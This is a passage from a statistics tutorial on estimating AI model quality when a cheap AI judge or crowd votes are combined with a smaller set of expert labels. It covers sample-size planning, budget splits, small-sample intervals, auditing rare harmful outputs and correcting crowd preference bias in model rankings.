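Kim warns that a pilot can also overestimate ρ² through overfitting, or because its items differ from those in the full evaluation. Kim suggests using a deliberately low value or calculating n over a plausible range. If the 100 pilot labels in the running example gave the correct value of 0.385, the team could plan with the lower end of the range, 0.21. It would then need about 820 labels, still 200 fewer than without the judge. A less cautious team could use 0.31, a lower limit that ρ² exceeds about four times in five, and plan for about 730.

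An underestimate of n is easy to correct if more experts are available. If the confidence interval is too wide once the planned labels are in, the team can add more randomly chosen items. This decision should depend only on the interval's width, because stopping when the estimate looks favourable would bias the estimate.

Pilot labels can count towards n if nobody used them to tune the judge. Reusing them is riskier if they were also used to decide how to divide the later labels between strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on 19 question-answering systems. Ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the pilot and later labels together contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

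The savings from stratifying and from correcting also overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Liu and colleagues divided items into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. The best fixed correction then reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1–5% on three collections of human preferences and on the question-answering systems.

A published ρ² is a poor substitute for a pilot, because ρ² depends on the true rate as well as on the judge. For yes-or-no labels,

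ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the share of answers that the judge passes. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.385 when the true rate is 0.60. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure is 0.34 at a true rate of 0.80 and 0.15 at 0.95. A judge that saved many labels on last year's model may therefore save few on a better one.

Measures of accuracy can be even more misleading when the outcome is rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* also planned a study of skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. The best model gave a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless image 83% of the time. Yet its ρ² was below 0.05, and it only reduced the number of expert labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296. In a study of average blood pressure, a model with a ρ² of 0.26 reduced the number from 187 to 142.

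Arawjo offers rough thresholds based on simulations with 1,000 items. The correction made each expert label worth about 1.6 labels on average when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use, since the gain at that level was only 6% in the least favourable setting. These gains are slightly smaller than the formula predicts, and the 0.2 threshold seems too strict for larger studies. By the formula, a judge with a ρ² of 0.2 would save about 180 of the 1,020 labels in the running example, which could be worth far more than the judge costs to run.

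Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each model or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected results below 15. These minimums are set because the statistical methods become unreliable in very small samples. Most comparisons between models need far more labels.

### Detecting a difference between two models

Comparing two models takes many more labels than measuring one. The aim is usually to detect a difference of a given size with 80% power, meaning that the 95% interval would exclude zero in 80% of repeated studies. For this, the true difference Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With n expert labels per model and no judge, the squared standard error is 2σ²/n, so

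n* = 2.80² × 2σ²/Δ² = 7.85 × 2σ²/Δ².

Detecting a three-point difference takes about 4,190 labels per model, assuming a variance of 0.24 for both. That is about four times the number needed to measure one model to within three points, because having error from two models doubles the number and requiring 80% power doubles it again. With a very large pool, using the judge reduces this to 4,190 × 0.615, or about 2,570 labels per model. At five minutes an answer, labelling both models would still take the experts about 430 hours.

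The next table gives the number of labels needed per model for other differences. The first three columns of numbers assume that each model answers its own independent set of prompts. The last column assumes that experts label both models' answers to the same prompts, and that the errors left after regression have a correlation of 0.3 between the models, as in the earlier pairing example.

| Difference to detect | Experts alone | Judge, 10,000 answers per model | Judge, very large pool | Judge, same prompts, very large pool |
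|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 240 | 230 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,510 | 980 | 930 | 650 |
| 3 points | 4,190 | 3,070 | 2,570 | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 9,420 | 9,090 | 5,790 | 4,050 |

A pool of 10,000 answers per model is plenty for measuring one model to within three points, but it is too small to get the full benefit of the judge when comparing two models that differ by three points or less. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number of expert labels needed by 30% in this case.

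In a paired design, the analyst can also apply the formulas to the difference between the two models' labels on each prompt. The relevant ρ² is the squared correlation between the expert's difference and the judge's difference. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either model alone. For example, a judge's labels might reflect how hard each prompt is, and so predict each model's results well, but not reflect which of two answers is better.

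Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this quantity to choose a judge, averaging the squared correlation over every pair of systems. With a very large pool, an average of 0.4 means that the correction saves about 40% of the expert labels on a typical comparison. The correlation's sign doesn't matter. A judge whose preferences run opposite to the experts' can still reduce the variance, because the fitted weight reverses its labels.

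Gao and colleagues also show that whether pairing is more efficient depends on how the two systems' scores vary together, so theory alone cannot determine it. On six data sets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, the paired design was generally better.

### When correction beats no correction

A team that can afford only a few dozen expert labels might wonder whether to leave the judge's average alone. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, gives one way to decide. The raw judge rate in the running example is biased by six points, so its mean squared error is 0.06² plus a tiny variance, or 0.0036. The regression estimator has almost no bias and a variance of about 0.148/n. It becomes the more accurate of the two when

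n > σ²(1 − ρ²)/bias² = 0.148/0.0036,

which is about 41 labels. The difference estimator needs about 49, compared with the 67 given earlier for expert labels alone and about 110 for error-rate inversion.

The smaller the judge's bias, the more expert labels are needed before correction helps, and the number rises quickly. If the judge had the same ρ² but a bias of two points, correction would need about 370 expert labels to reduce the typical error. So correcting a nearly unbiased judge with few labels can make the estimate worse.

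This rule is hard to use in practice because the analyst learns the bias only from the expert labels. With 41 of them, the estimated gap between expert and judge would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the team could not tell a bias of six points from none. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 12 points at 41 labels, which reflects its real uncertainty. The raw rate's margin of 0.9 points understates its likely error, and its interval almost never contains the true rate.

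Lee and colleagues derive a much lower break-even point for inversion by comparing only the bias. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the number of expert labels must exceed roughly 2q/(2q − 1)². That is about 4 when q is 0.8, 30 when it is 0.6 and 110 when it is 0.55. This break-even point is little help in deciding how many labels a study needs, because it ignores variance, the main weakness of inversion.

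### Dividing a budget between experts and the judge

So far the pool size, N, has been fixed. A team that can generate as many answers as it likes can also choose N, and Tenenbein's 1970 paper showed how to do so.

Let c_Y be the cost of an expert label and c_S the cost of a cheap one, so that the total cost is c_Y n + c_S N. At the best split, another dollar spent on experts must reduce the variance by as much as another dollar spent on the judge. Otherwise, moving money from one to the other would help. Differentiating the two terms of the variance gives

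σ²(1 − ρ²)/(c_Y n²) = σ²ρ²/(c_S N²),

and therefore

n/N = √[(c_S/c_Y) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²].

If an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge label, experts should label √(0.001 × 0.615/0.385), or 4%, of the items in the running example. For a three-point margin, the cheapest plan uses about 650 expert labels and a pool of 16,000 items. It costs as much as 662 expert labels, compared with the 1,020 expert labels needed without the judge. The exact split hardly matters, since the earlier plan, with 660 expert labels and a pool of 10,000, costs less than 1% more.

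The cost ratio matters more when the cheap rater is a person. The table gives the best split for a rater with the same ρ² at different prices.

| Cost of an expert label relative to a cheap one | Share of items experts should label | Total cost relative to experts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4% | 65% |
| 100 times | 13% | 72% |
| 20 times | 28% | 85% |
| 10 times | 40% | 96% |

A crowd worker who costs a tenth as much as an expert would save only 4% of the budget. In general, the cheap rater is worth paying for only if

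c_S/c_Y < [1 − √(1 − ρ²)]²/ρ².

In the running example, this means an expert label must cost more than about eight times as much as a cheap one. AI labels usually meet this condition easily, but crowd labels may not, especially when a study pays several workers to rate each item.

Some teams use a strong AI model in place of experts, which also narrows the cost gap between the reference labels and the judge's. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much as their judge. By their formula, GPT-5 should have labelled about 17% of the items to minimise the variance for the money spent. They had it label 5%, which reduced precision, but they still ranked the models with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. If one calibration is used for several models, the best share rises, because each expensive label improves several estimates. This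 depends on the judge's errors being similar for all of those models.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the cost calculation to individual items. Its method builds on active inference and gives each item the probability of going to the expensive rater that minimises the error for a given budget, which covers both raters.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

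The proof has two parts. The first concerns yes-or-no labels on a random expert subsample, where the estimator uses only the two labels for each item, not the text. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that no such estimator can have lower variance than the regression estimator with the best weight. Each expert label can therefore be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone, which is Kim's floor in another form.

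The second part shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on a share no larger than θ, the model's true rate. Each expert label is then worth at most two expert labels used without the judge. In a two-choice test, for instance, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the upper bound on agreement means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

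Dorner and colleagues prove this with calculus, but counting errors gives the same result for a judge with a positive J. Under the condition, the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The judge's errors are the good answers it rejects plus the failures it misses, and the model's failures are those the judge catches plus those it misses. The missed failures appear in both totals, so the judge must reject at least as many good answers as it catches failures. At least half of the answers it rejects are therefore good.

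The best weight λ is the share of acceptable answers among those the judge passes, minus the share among those it rejects. The first share is at most 1 and the second is at least one half, so λ is at most one half. Since ρ² = J × λ and J is at most 1, ρ² is also at most one half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge rejects 80 of the correct answers and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so it agrees with the experts on 88% of answers, but only 60 of its 140 rejections are right. J is 0.51, λ is 0.38 and ρ² is about 0.20, so the judge saves at most a fifth of the expert labels. The saving would approach the limit of one half only if the model rarely failed and the judge rejected nearly all of the wrong answers and about as many correct ones.

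High agreement with experts does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge agrees with the experts on 82% of answers, the same rate as in the running example. This judge has no bias, but its ρ² is zero, so using it saves no expert labels.

The judge saves even fewer expert labels when it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the model is right on every item that the judge would get right. Then whenever the model fails, the judge makes the same mistake and passes the answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 1/9 in this case, so each expert label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

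They also calculated how far an AI judge could reduce the number of expert labels needed on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the reduction was less than half unless the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which uses expert comparisons of chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as the judge came close to halving the number for some models but never did. Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the reduction, but it stayed below half when Llama judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

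The theorem compares the judge with the model it evaluates, so the limit still applies to a newer judge if the models have improved as well. The judge in the running example does not meet the condition, because it agrees with experts on 82% of answers and the model's true rate is only 60%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would meet the condition for any model with a true rate of at least 87.5%, but its ρ² would then fall to 0.27 or less.

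A judge that makes clearly fewer errors than the model it evaluates can further reduce the number of expert labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is at most 1, prediction-powered inference can reduce this number by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge with half as many errors as the model could therefore reduce it by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator, such as the cell classifier with a ρ² of 0.98.

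The condition applies differently to win rates against other models. A model that wins half of its comparisons scores 0.5, so any judge that agrees with more than half of the votes falls outside the condition. Savings beyond a factor of two are still uncommon, because they require a ρ² above 0.5, which none of the seven judges in Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test reached.

The limit also assumes that experts label a simple random subsample. The theorem applies to the earlier example of rare failures, because 99% of the outputs were harmless and the judge agreed with the experts on about 95%. Yet using that judge to choose which outputs the experts read saved almost 60% of the labels. Gains this large require failures to be concentrated where the judge predicts them. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and had Claude judge GPT-4, correction within a subject gave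 a gain of more than a factor of two in only six subjects.

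## Small expert subsamples and rare failures

The planning formulas treat the weight λ as known and the corrected estimate as roughly normal. Both assumptions are good approximations with 300 labels and a true rate of 0.60, but they can be badly wrong with 20 labels or when only 1% of outputs are failures.

Suppose experts label just 20 answers in the running example. The best λ is 0.64, but an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.2, so the analyst could easily use 0.4 or 0.9. The analyst also uses those 20 labels to calculate the experts' average and the variance for the confidence interval, so errors in all three estimates can be correlated. When the rate is near 0 or 1, the distribution of estimates is also skewed, so a symmetric interval fits it poorly.

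### When the correction costs more than it saves

In large samples, the regression estimator (PPI++) never has a higher variance than the expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones when the pool is unlimited. If expert and cheap labels jointly follow a normal distribution, the variance of PPI++ divided by that of the experts' average is

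[n − (n − 2)ρ²] / (n − 1).

PPI++ is therefore better only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2), or equivalently n > 2 + 1/ρ².

If the judge is useless, using its ratings multiplies the variance of the estimate by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of expert labels. With 20 labels, the variance is about 5% higher than if the analyst had ignored the judge.

A cross-fitted version estimates λ for each half of the labels from the other half. Each λ comes from only n/2 labels, so the condition becomes |ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2). The table applies both conditions to judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, again with a true rate of 0.60.

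| Sensitivity and specificity | ρ² | Labels needed to beat experts alone | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 29 | 58 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 107 | 214 |

These thresholds are low for any judge worth using, but yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for the cross-fitted version that holds for almost any distribution:

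variance = (1/n) × [σ²(1 − ρ²) + V/Var(S) + 2T²/(n × Var(S)²)].

V is the variance of the covariance estimated from half the labels, and T is the average of (Y − θ)(S − mean of S)², which measures skew. The first term in the bracket is the large-sample result. The other two come from estimating λ, and they shrink as n grows. For 20 labels in the running example, the formula gives a variance 27% below that of the experts alone, rather than the 38.5% from the large-sample formula.

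Rare failures change the answer much more. In the earlier example with 1% harmful outputs, the judge's ρ² is about 0.10, so the normal rule gives a break-even point of 24 random labels for the cross-fitted version. The exact formula gives about 280. They differ because 24 random outputs include no harmful ones 79% of the time, and the labels then carry no information about how the judge treats harmful outputs.

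Mani and colleagues found a smaller version of this gap in the protein-structure data from the original PPI paper, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At that correlation, the normal rule requires 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting, but PPI++ needed 10, or 20 with cross-fitting.

### Intervals that always look narrower

Standard software estimates λ and then calculates the variance as if λ had been fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited pool, the usual plug-in calculation gives a smaller variance than the expert labels alone unless the estimated covariance is exactly zero. Even a judge that scored at random would therefore appear to narrow the interval.

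On the protein data with 20 labels, PPI++ without cross-fitting gave intervals that contained the true value only 87% of the time, a lower rate than for cross-fitted PPI++ or the expert labels alone. Cross-fitting splits the labels, which makes the interval more reliable but the estimate noisier, so the version without it tended to have the smaller error.

Using the same labels twice also biases the estimate. For a yes-or-no judge that passes (or flags) a share p of the items, Mani and colleagues' formula for the bias reduces to

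bias = −λ(1 − 2p)/n.

With 20 labels in the running example, this is an overestimate of one percentage point, which is negligible compared with the standard error. Even a single slope can overfit when there are only a few failures. In the rare-failure example, 50 random labels would give an average estimate of 0.76% when the true rate is 1%.

### Shrinking the weight

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested PPI++ on more than 50,000 chatbot replies that people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. They estimated refusal rates from small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled replies, repeating each setting 350 times. Compared with using the human labels alone, PPI++ reduced the average error by about 30% for some chatbots but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

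Their main remedy is to shrink λ towards zero with ridge regression:

λ = Cov(Y, S) / (Var(S) + α),

where cross-validation on the labelled replies sets the penalty α. An alternative replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits yes-or-no labels better. Where PPI++ did worse than the human labels alone, both alternatives did about 10% better than those labels. The gains were largest at around 20 labels. With more, the ridge version converged to ordinary PPI++, while the S-shaped version sometimes became much less accurate as the labelled sample approached the size of the unlabelled one.

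Eyre and Madras suspect that PPI++ fails when the cheap labels have a low variance, and they derive a formula for the variance that estimating λ adds. The formula includes the squared average of the cheap labels, which cannot be right, because adding a constant to every cheap label leaves the estimate unchanged. The derivation omits a covariance that cancels this term. If the analyst estimates λ on separate data, the added variance is

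Var(λ) × Var(S) × (1/n + 1/N),

which agrees with Mani and colleagues' result for an unlimited pool. Low variance is not a problem in itself either. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold and divide λ by ten, with no effect on the estimate. For yes-or-no labels, however, a low variance means that one of the two verdicts is rare, so a small sample may contain only one or two examples of it.

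Arawjo takes a different approach in evalstats, the software that accompanies the paper. It resamples the labelled items 800 times and calculates τ, the share of resamples in which the estimated λ is at least 0.5. It then uses

w × (estimated λ) + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n/(n + 20).

With 20 labels, an estimate of 0.64 and a τ of 0.75, the weight would be 0.70. The software also widens the interval to reflect uncertainty in λ. Because τ is a probability and not an estimate of the best weight, the justification for this rule is its performance in simulations. Arawjo reports that the rule can lose a few points of power when the judge is very good.

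### Testing the corrections with 15 to 80 labels

The evalstats simulations cover nine common significance tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and rank tests. For each test, Arawjo created 2,046 null scenarios, in which the groups did not differ, and ran each scenario 200 times. The scenarios varied in judge bias, noise level, pool size (60 to 400 items) and number of expert labels (15, 30 or 80). A test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of these runs.

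| | Corrected tests | Raw judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, simulated judges | 4.4–5.3% | 15–17% |
| False positives, real judges | 4.3–5.9% | 57–97% |

The ranges show averages for the nine tests. In each test's worst scenario, the corrected false-positive rate was between 10% and 12.5%. That is close to what chance alone would produce. With only 200 runs per scenario, even a perfect test would reach about 11% in the worst of 2,046 scenarios.

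The real-judge results come from translations, app reviews, privacy ratings and Chatbot Arena votes. The raw scores did so badly partly because Arawjo deliberately had a different judge score each group. The corrected tests also found more real differences. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the five two-group tests had 33–48% power, compared with 15–23% when using the expert labels alone.

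A more realistic check used 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the averaged scores of six AI judges did (p = 0.0002). Arawjo then drew a human-labelled sample of 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of the draws. The judges' weighted kappa with the raters was typically 0.63, which many researchers would accept as validation.

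The minimum of 15 labels in evalstats is a judgement, not a mathematical threshold. Arawjo found that controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at 15 labels, and cites Eyre and Madras's poor results with very few labels. The advice to collect at least 30 labels leaves more room for error. Neither number is safe to rely on for rare failures, because the 2,046 scenarios used continuous and 1-to-5 scores, not yes-or-no labels.

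### Choosing an interval for few labels

The usual intervals can fail in small samples even without an AI judge. Arawjo compared 95% intervals for a simple average of yes-or-no labels at 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulations per setting.

| Interval | Coverage, 15 labels | Coverage, 50 labels | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 69.4% | 87.8% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
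| t | 72.2% | 87.8% | 16.6% | 0.205 |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 96.3% | 94.7% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The bootstrap and t intervals fail because they estimate uncertainty only from the variation in the sample. If 2% of items are failures, a random sample of 15 items contains none 74% of the time. All the labels are then identical, so every resample is the same and both intervals shrink to a single point at zero.

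The other three intervals are based on the probability of the observed count under different possible rates, so they keep a sensible width. Wilson's interval uses a normal approximation to that probability, and Clopper–Pearson uses the exact binomial distribution. The Jeffreys interval combines the data with a prior that favours rates near 0 and 1. Arawjo recommends Wilson for everyday use. Clopper–Pearson is wider, but its coverage never fell below 95%, which matters when a claim has to hold whatever the true rate is.

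The choice of interval method matters less for scores from 1 to 5. With 15 labels, t intervals covered the true average 94.5% of the time and bootstrap intervals 92.1%. But for the difference between two models on the same 15 yes-or-no items, bootstrap intervals covered the true value only 63% of the time. The bootstrap intervals that earlier studies used for calibration are reasonable with hundreds of labels, but not with a few dozen.

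The confidence interval around a corrected estimate can shrink to a single point in the same way. If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 labelled items, the estimated gap between them is zero and so is its standard error. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly rejects. The difference estimator would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which better reflects the uncertainty from having only 30 labelled items.

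### When the experts find no missed failures

In the rare-failure example, the best allocation of 300 expert labels puts 94 on flagged outputs and 206 on unflagged ones. Harmful outputs make up 0.21% of the unflagged ones. The probability that 206 random unflagged outputs include none of them is

(1 − 0.0021)^206 ≈ 0.65.

So about two times in three, the experts see no missed failures. The next table shows the possible results if they find 13 harmful outputs, the expected number, among the 94 flagged ones.

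| Missed failures found | Probability | Estimated harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 28% | 1.3% |
| 2 or more | 7% | 1.7% or more |

The most likely estimate is too low, as it was with only 50 labels on unflagged outputs. With no failures among the 206, the usual formula gives a variance of zero for the unflagged outputs and an interval of 0.4% to 1.2% for the whole pool. That interval happens to include the true rate, but it does not account for missed failures.

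To find out how many failures the experts could have overlooked by chance, let r be the unknown harmful rate among unflagged outputs. The probability of finding none in n random outputs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. For n = 206, the limit is 1.44%, nearly seven times the actual rate of 0.21%. If the experts had found one failure, the limit would have been about 2.3%.

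For the same result, Wilson's one-sided limit is 1.30% and the Jeffreys limit is 0.93%, both lower than the exact limit. If the real rate of missed failures were 1%, the experts would still find none 13% of the time, and the Jeffreys limit would then be too low. The exact limit is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate, so it is the safer choice for an audit.

Since the limit is roughly 3/n, tightening it tenfold takes ten times as many labels. To get from 1.44% to 0.144%, experts would have to read about 2,070 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. At five minutes each, that is more than 170 hours of work. In this example, the attempt would almost certainly fail because the true rate is higher than 0.144%. The experts would find about four missed failures on average, and with exactly four the upper limit would be about 0.44%. Moving all 300 of the original labels to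 unflagged outputs would lower the limit only from 1.44% to 1.0%.

After finding no harmful outputs among the 206 unflagged ones, auditors can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of all unflagged outputs are harmful by the experts' standard. This doesn't show that the judge catches every failure, because missed failures could still make up 1.36% of the whole pool, compared with the estimated 0.8% that the judge caught. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 37%, although the sample estimate is 100%.

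A claim about the whole pool also has to allow for uncertainty in the flagged outputs. One cautious method calculates a 97.5% upper limit for each group, so that both limits hold at least 95% of the time. With 13 harmful outputs among the 94 flagged ones, the limits are 22.5% for flagged outputs and 1.8% for unflagged ones. Weighting them by the groups' shares of the pool gives

0.0575 × 22.5% + 0.9425 × 1.8% ≈ 3.0%.

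The audit can therefore report an estimate of 0.8% and an upper limit of 3.0%. The team can't show that fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful, however many labels it collects, because the true rate is exactly 1%. It could show that the rate is below 2%, but it would need more than 300 labels.

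## Correcting crowd preference labels

Crowd workers often see two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one instead of grading each answer. The cheap label S is now the crowd's vote, and the expert label Y is an expert's choice between the same two answers. The true rate θ is model A's win rate, the share of pairs in which experts prefer its answer to model B's.

### Order, ties and shared tastes

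Some voters favour whichever answer they see first. Suppose model A's true win rate is 60%, and the crowd picks the first answer regardless of quality on 20% of pairs and agrees with the experts on the rest. If A's answer always comes first, A gets 68% of the votes. With random order it gets 58%, because the careless votes split evenly. Random order stops the habit from favouring one model, but the careless votes still pull every win rate towards 50%. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) define a model's win rate as the average over both orders. Experts should also see the answers in random order.

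A model's win rate depends on how the analyst counts ties. Suppose experts prefer A on 45% of pairs, prefer B on 30% and call the rest ties. A's win rate is 45% if a tie counts as a win for neither model, the convention Chatzi and colleagues use. It is 57.5% if a tie counts as half a win, as *OSCAR* (2026) codes human votes, and 60% if the analyst drops ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also tests models that give ties their own probability. Any of these conventions works if the analyst applies it to both expert and crowd labels. Counting ties as half-wins gives a label three possible values, but the difference and regression estimators still apply unchanged.

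Averaging over more raters cancels independent mistakes but not tastes that many raters share, so shared tastes are harder to correct. For example, a crowd may like long, confident or neatly formatted answers more than experts do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's views. They suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' votes in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this.

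### What agreement between raters cannot reveal

Several methods try to estimate raters' accuracy without any expert labels. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for clinicians assessing the same patients. The method starts from the majority label on each item, estimates each rater's error rates against those labels, then recalculates the labels with more weight on the raters who seem accurate. It repeats these steps until the results stabilize.

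*The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) studies a simpler design in which the cheap rater classifies some items twice. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the two classifications disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of items. The analyst solves for q, then corrects the rate estimated from the cheap rater's labels as in error-rate inversion. With q = 0.95, a true rate of 25% and a gold standard 100 times as expensive as the cheap rater, the standard error was a quarter of that from the better conventional design on the same budget.

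Both methods assume that errors are independent once the true label is known. That assumption fails in the following example. Model A writes longer answers than model B, and experts prefer A on 5,000 of 10,000 pairs. On 2,000 of the pairs where experts prefer B, A's answer looks more impressive. Each crowd rater votes for the more impressive-looking answer 90% of the time, independently of the other raters.

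| Method | A's estimated win rate |
|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 66.0% |
| Majority of three votes | 68.9% |
| Majority of a very large crowd | 70.0% |
| Dawid–Skene or repeated classification | 70.0% |
| Experts | 50.0% |

More votes make the estimate worse because they remove the random mistakes that had partly offset the raters' shared mistake. Two raters disagree on 18% of pairs, which implies q = 0.9, so repeated classification gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70. Dawid–Skene also estimates that each rater is 90% accurate, although a rater agrees with the experts on only 74% of pairs. With three votes on each pair, its 95% interval would extend only about one point either side of 70%.

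Checking the votes alone cannot reveal the error, because the crowd votes exactly as it would if A were better on 70% of pairs and the raters made independent mistakes. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) has the same problem, as does any other method that uses only the raters' comparisons.

Repeated classification with only two labels per item also needs an assumption about how sensitivity relates to specificity. When Bekmetjev and colleagues wrongly assumed that sensitivity and specificity were equal, the estimate was as much as 12.6 points too high.

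### A corrected win rate

If experts prefer A in 150 of 300 random pairs, and the majority of three crowd raters prefers A in 207 of them, the mean gap is (150 − 207)/300 = −0.19. The difference estimator then gives 0.689 − 0.19, or about 0.50.

The regression estimator uses λ = 0.66 and gives almost the same figure, with a standard error of 2.3 points compared with 2.9 for the expert choices alone. Combined with the crowd votes, the 300 expert choices give the same precision as about 470 expert choices alone. That number would be about 400 with one crowd vote per pair and about 510 with unlimited votes. Extra votes improve precision, but the shared bias limits the gain.

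Whether extra crowd votes are worth buying depends on how much an expert choice costs relative to a crowd vote. Under the cost formula for two raters, one crowd vote per pair is slightly cheaper than three for the same precision if an expert choice costs 50 times as much as a crowd vote. Three are cheaper if it costs 100 times as much.

Experts should check pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. Suppose a manager instead picks ten raters and has experts check 30 pairs from each. If the gaps between expert and crowd labels have a correlation of 0.05 within a rater's work, the variance of the average gap is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as large, and the 300 checks give about as much precision as 120 random ones.

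### Turning corrected votes into a ranking

With many models, some pairs may never meet. The data in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* covered 129 chatbots but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairings. Analysts therefore usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score s and sets

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

A lead of 0.4 in the score corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so analysts often make the scores add up to zero. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, the model assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons. It also assumes transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C even if A and C have never been compared.

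As in other comparisons between models, one mean gap between expert and crowd votes is not enough to correct all the votes. If the data record whether the left-hand answer won and the order is random, experts and crowd both choose the left about half the time, so the mean gap is near zero however strongly the crowd favours long answers. The analyst can instead compute a corrected outcome for each comparison, as in design-based supervised learning, and use these outcomes in the Bradley–Terry fit. Each model's expected number of wins under the fit then equals its corrected number of wins.

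The next table adds a model C, which writes short answers like B's. A's answers also fool the crowd in a fifth of the comparisons with C. Each pairing has the same number of comparisons.

| | Crowd majority | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 68.9% | 50% |
| A beats C | 73.6% | 55% |
| B beats C | 59.4% | 60% |
| Score of A | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Score of B | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score of C | −0.47 | −0.20 |

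The crowd puts A far ahead. After correction, B is slightly ahead because it does better than A against C, although A and B tie when compared directly. With 300 expert choices per pairing, B's lead of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the order of A and B remains uncertain.

For intervals that generalise to new prompts and new raters, the analyst can resample both:

1. Draw prompts with replacement, keeping those that experts labelled separate from the rest.
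2. Draw crowd raters with replacement.
3. Weight each vote by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn.
4. Recalculate the corrected outcomes and refit the scores.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores or ranks.

Resampling raters matters most when each one labels many pairs. In the Chatbot Arena data that Chatzi and colleagues used, 13,383 people cast 33,481 votes, an average of 2.5 each, whereas a paid annotator may label a thousand pairs a week. There are usually too few experts to resample this way, so the interval applies only to the panel that did the labelling.

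### Tests on model rankings

The main tests of these rankings use human votes as the trusted label and an AI judge as the cheap one. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, suggest that the same method could combine crowd labels with expert ones, but did not try it. For a Bradley–Terry fit, their method minimises
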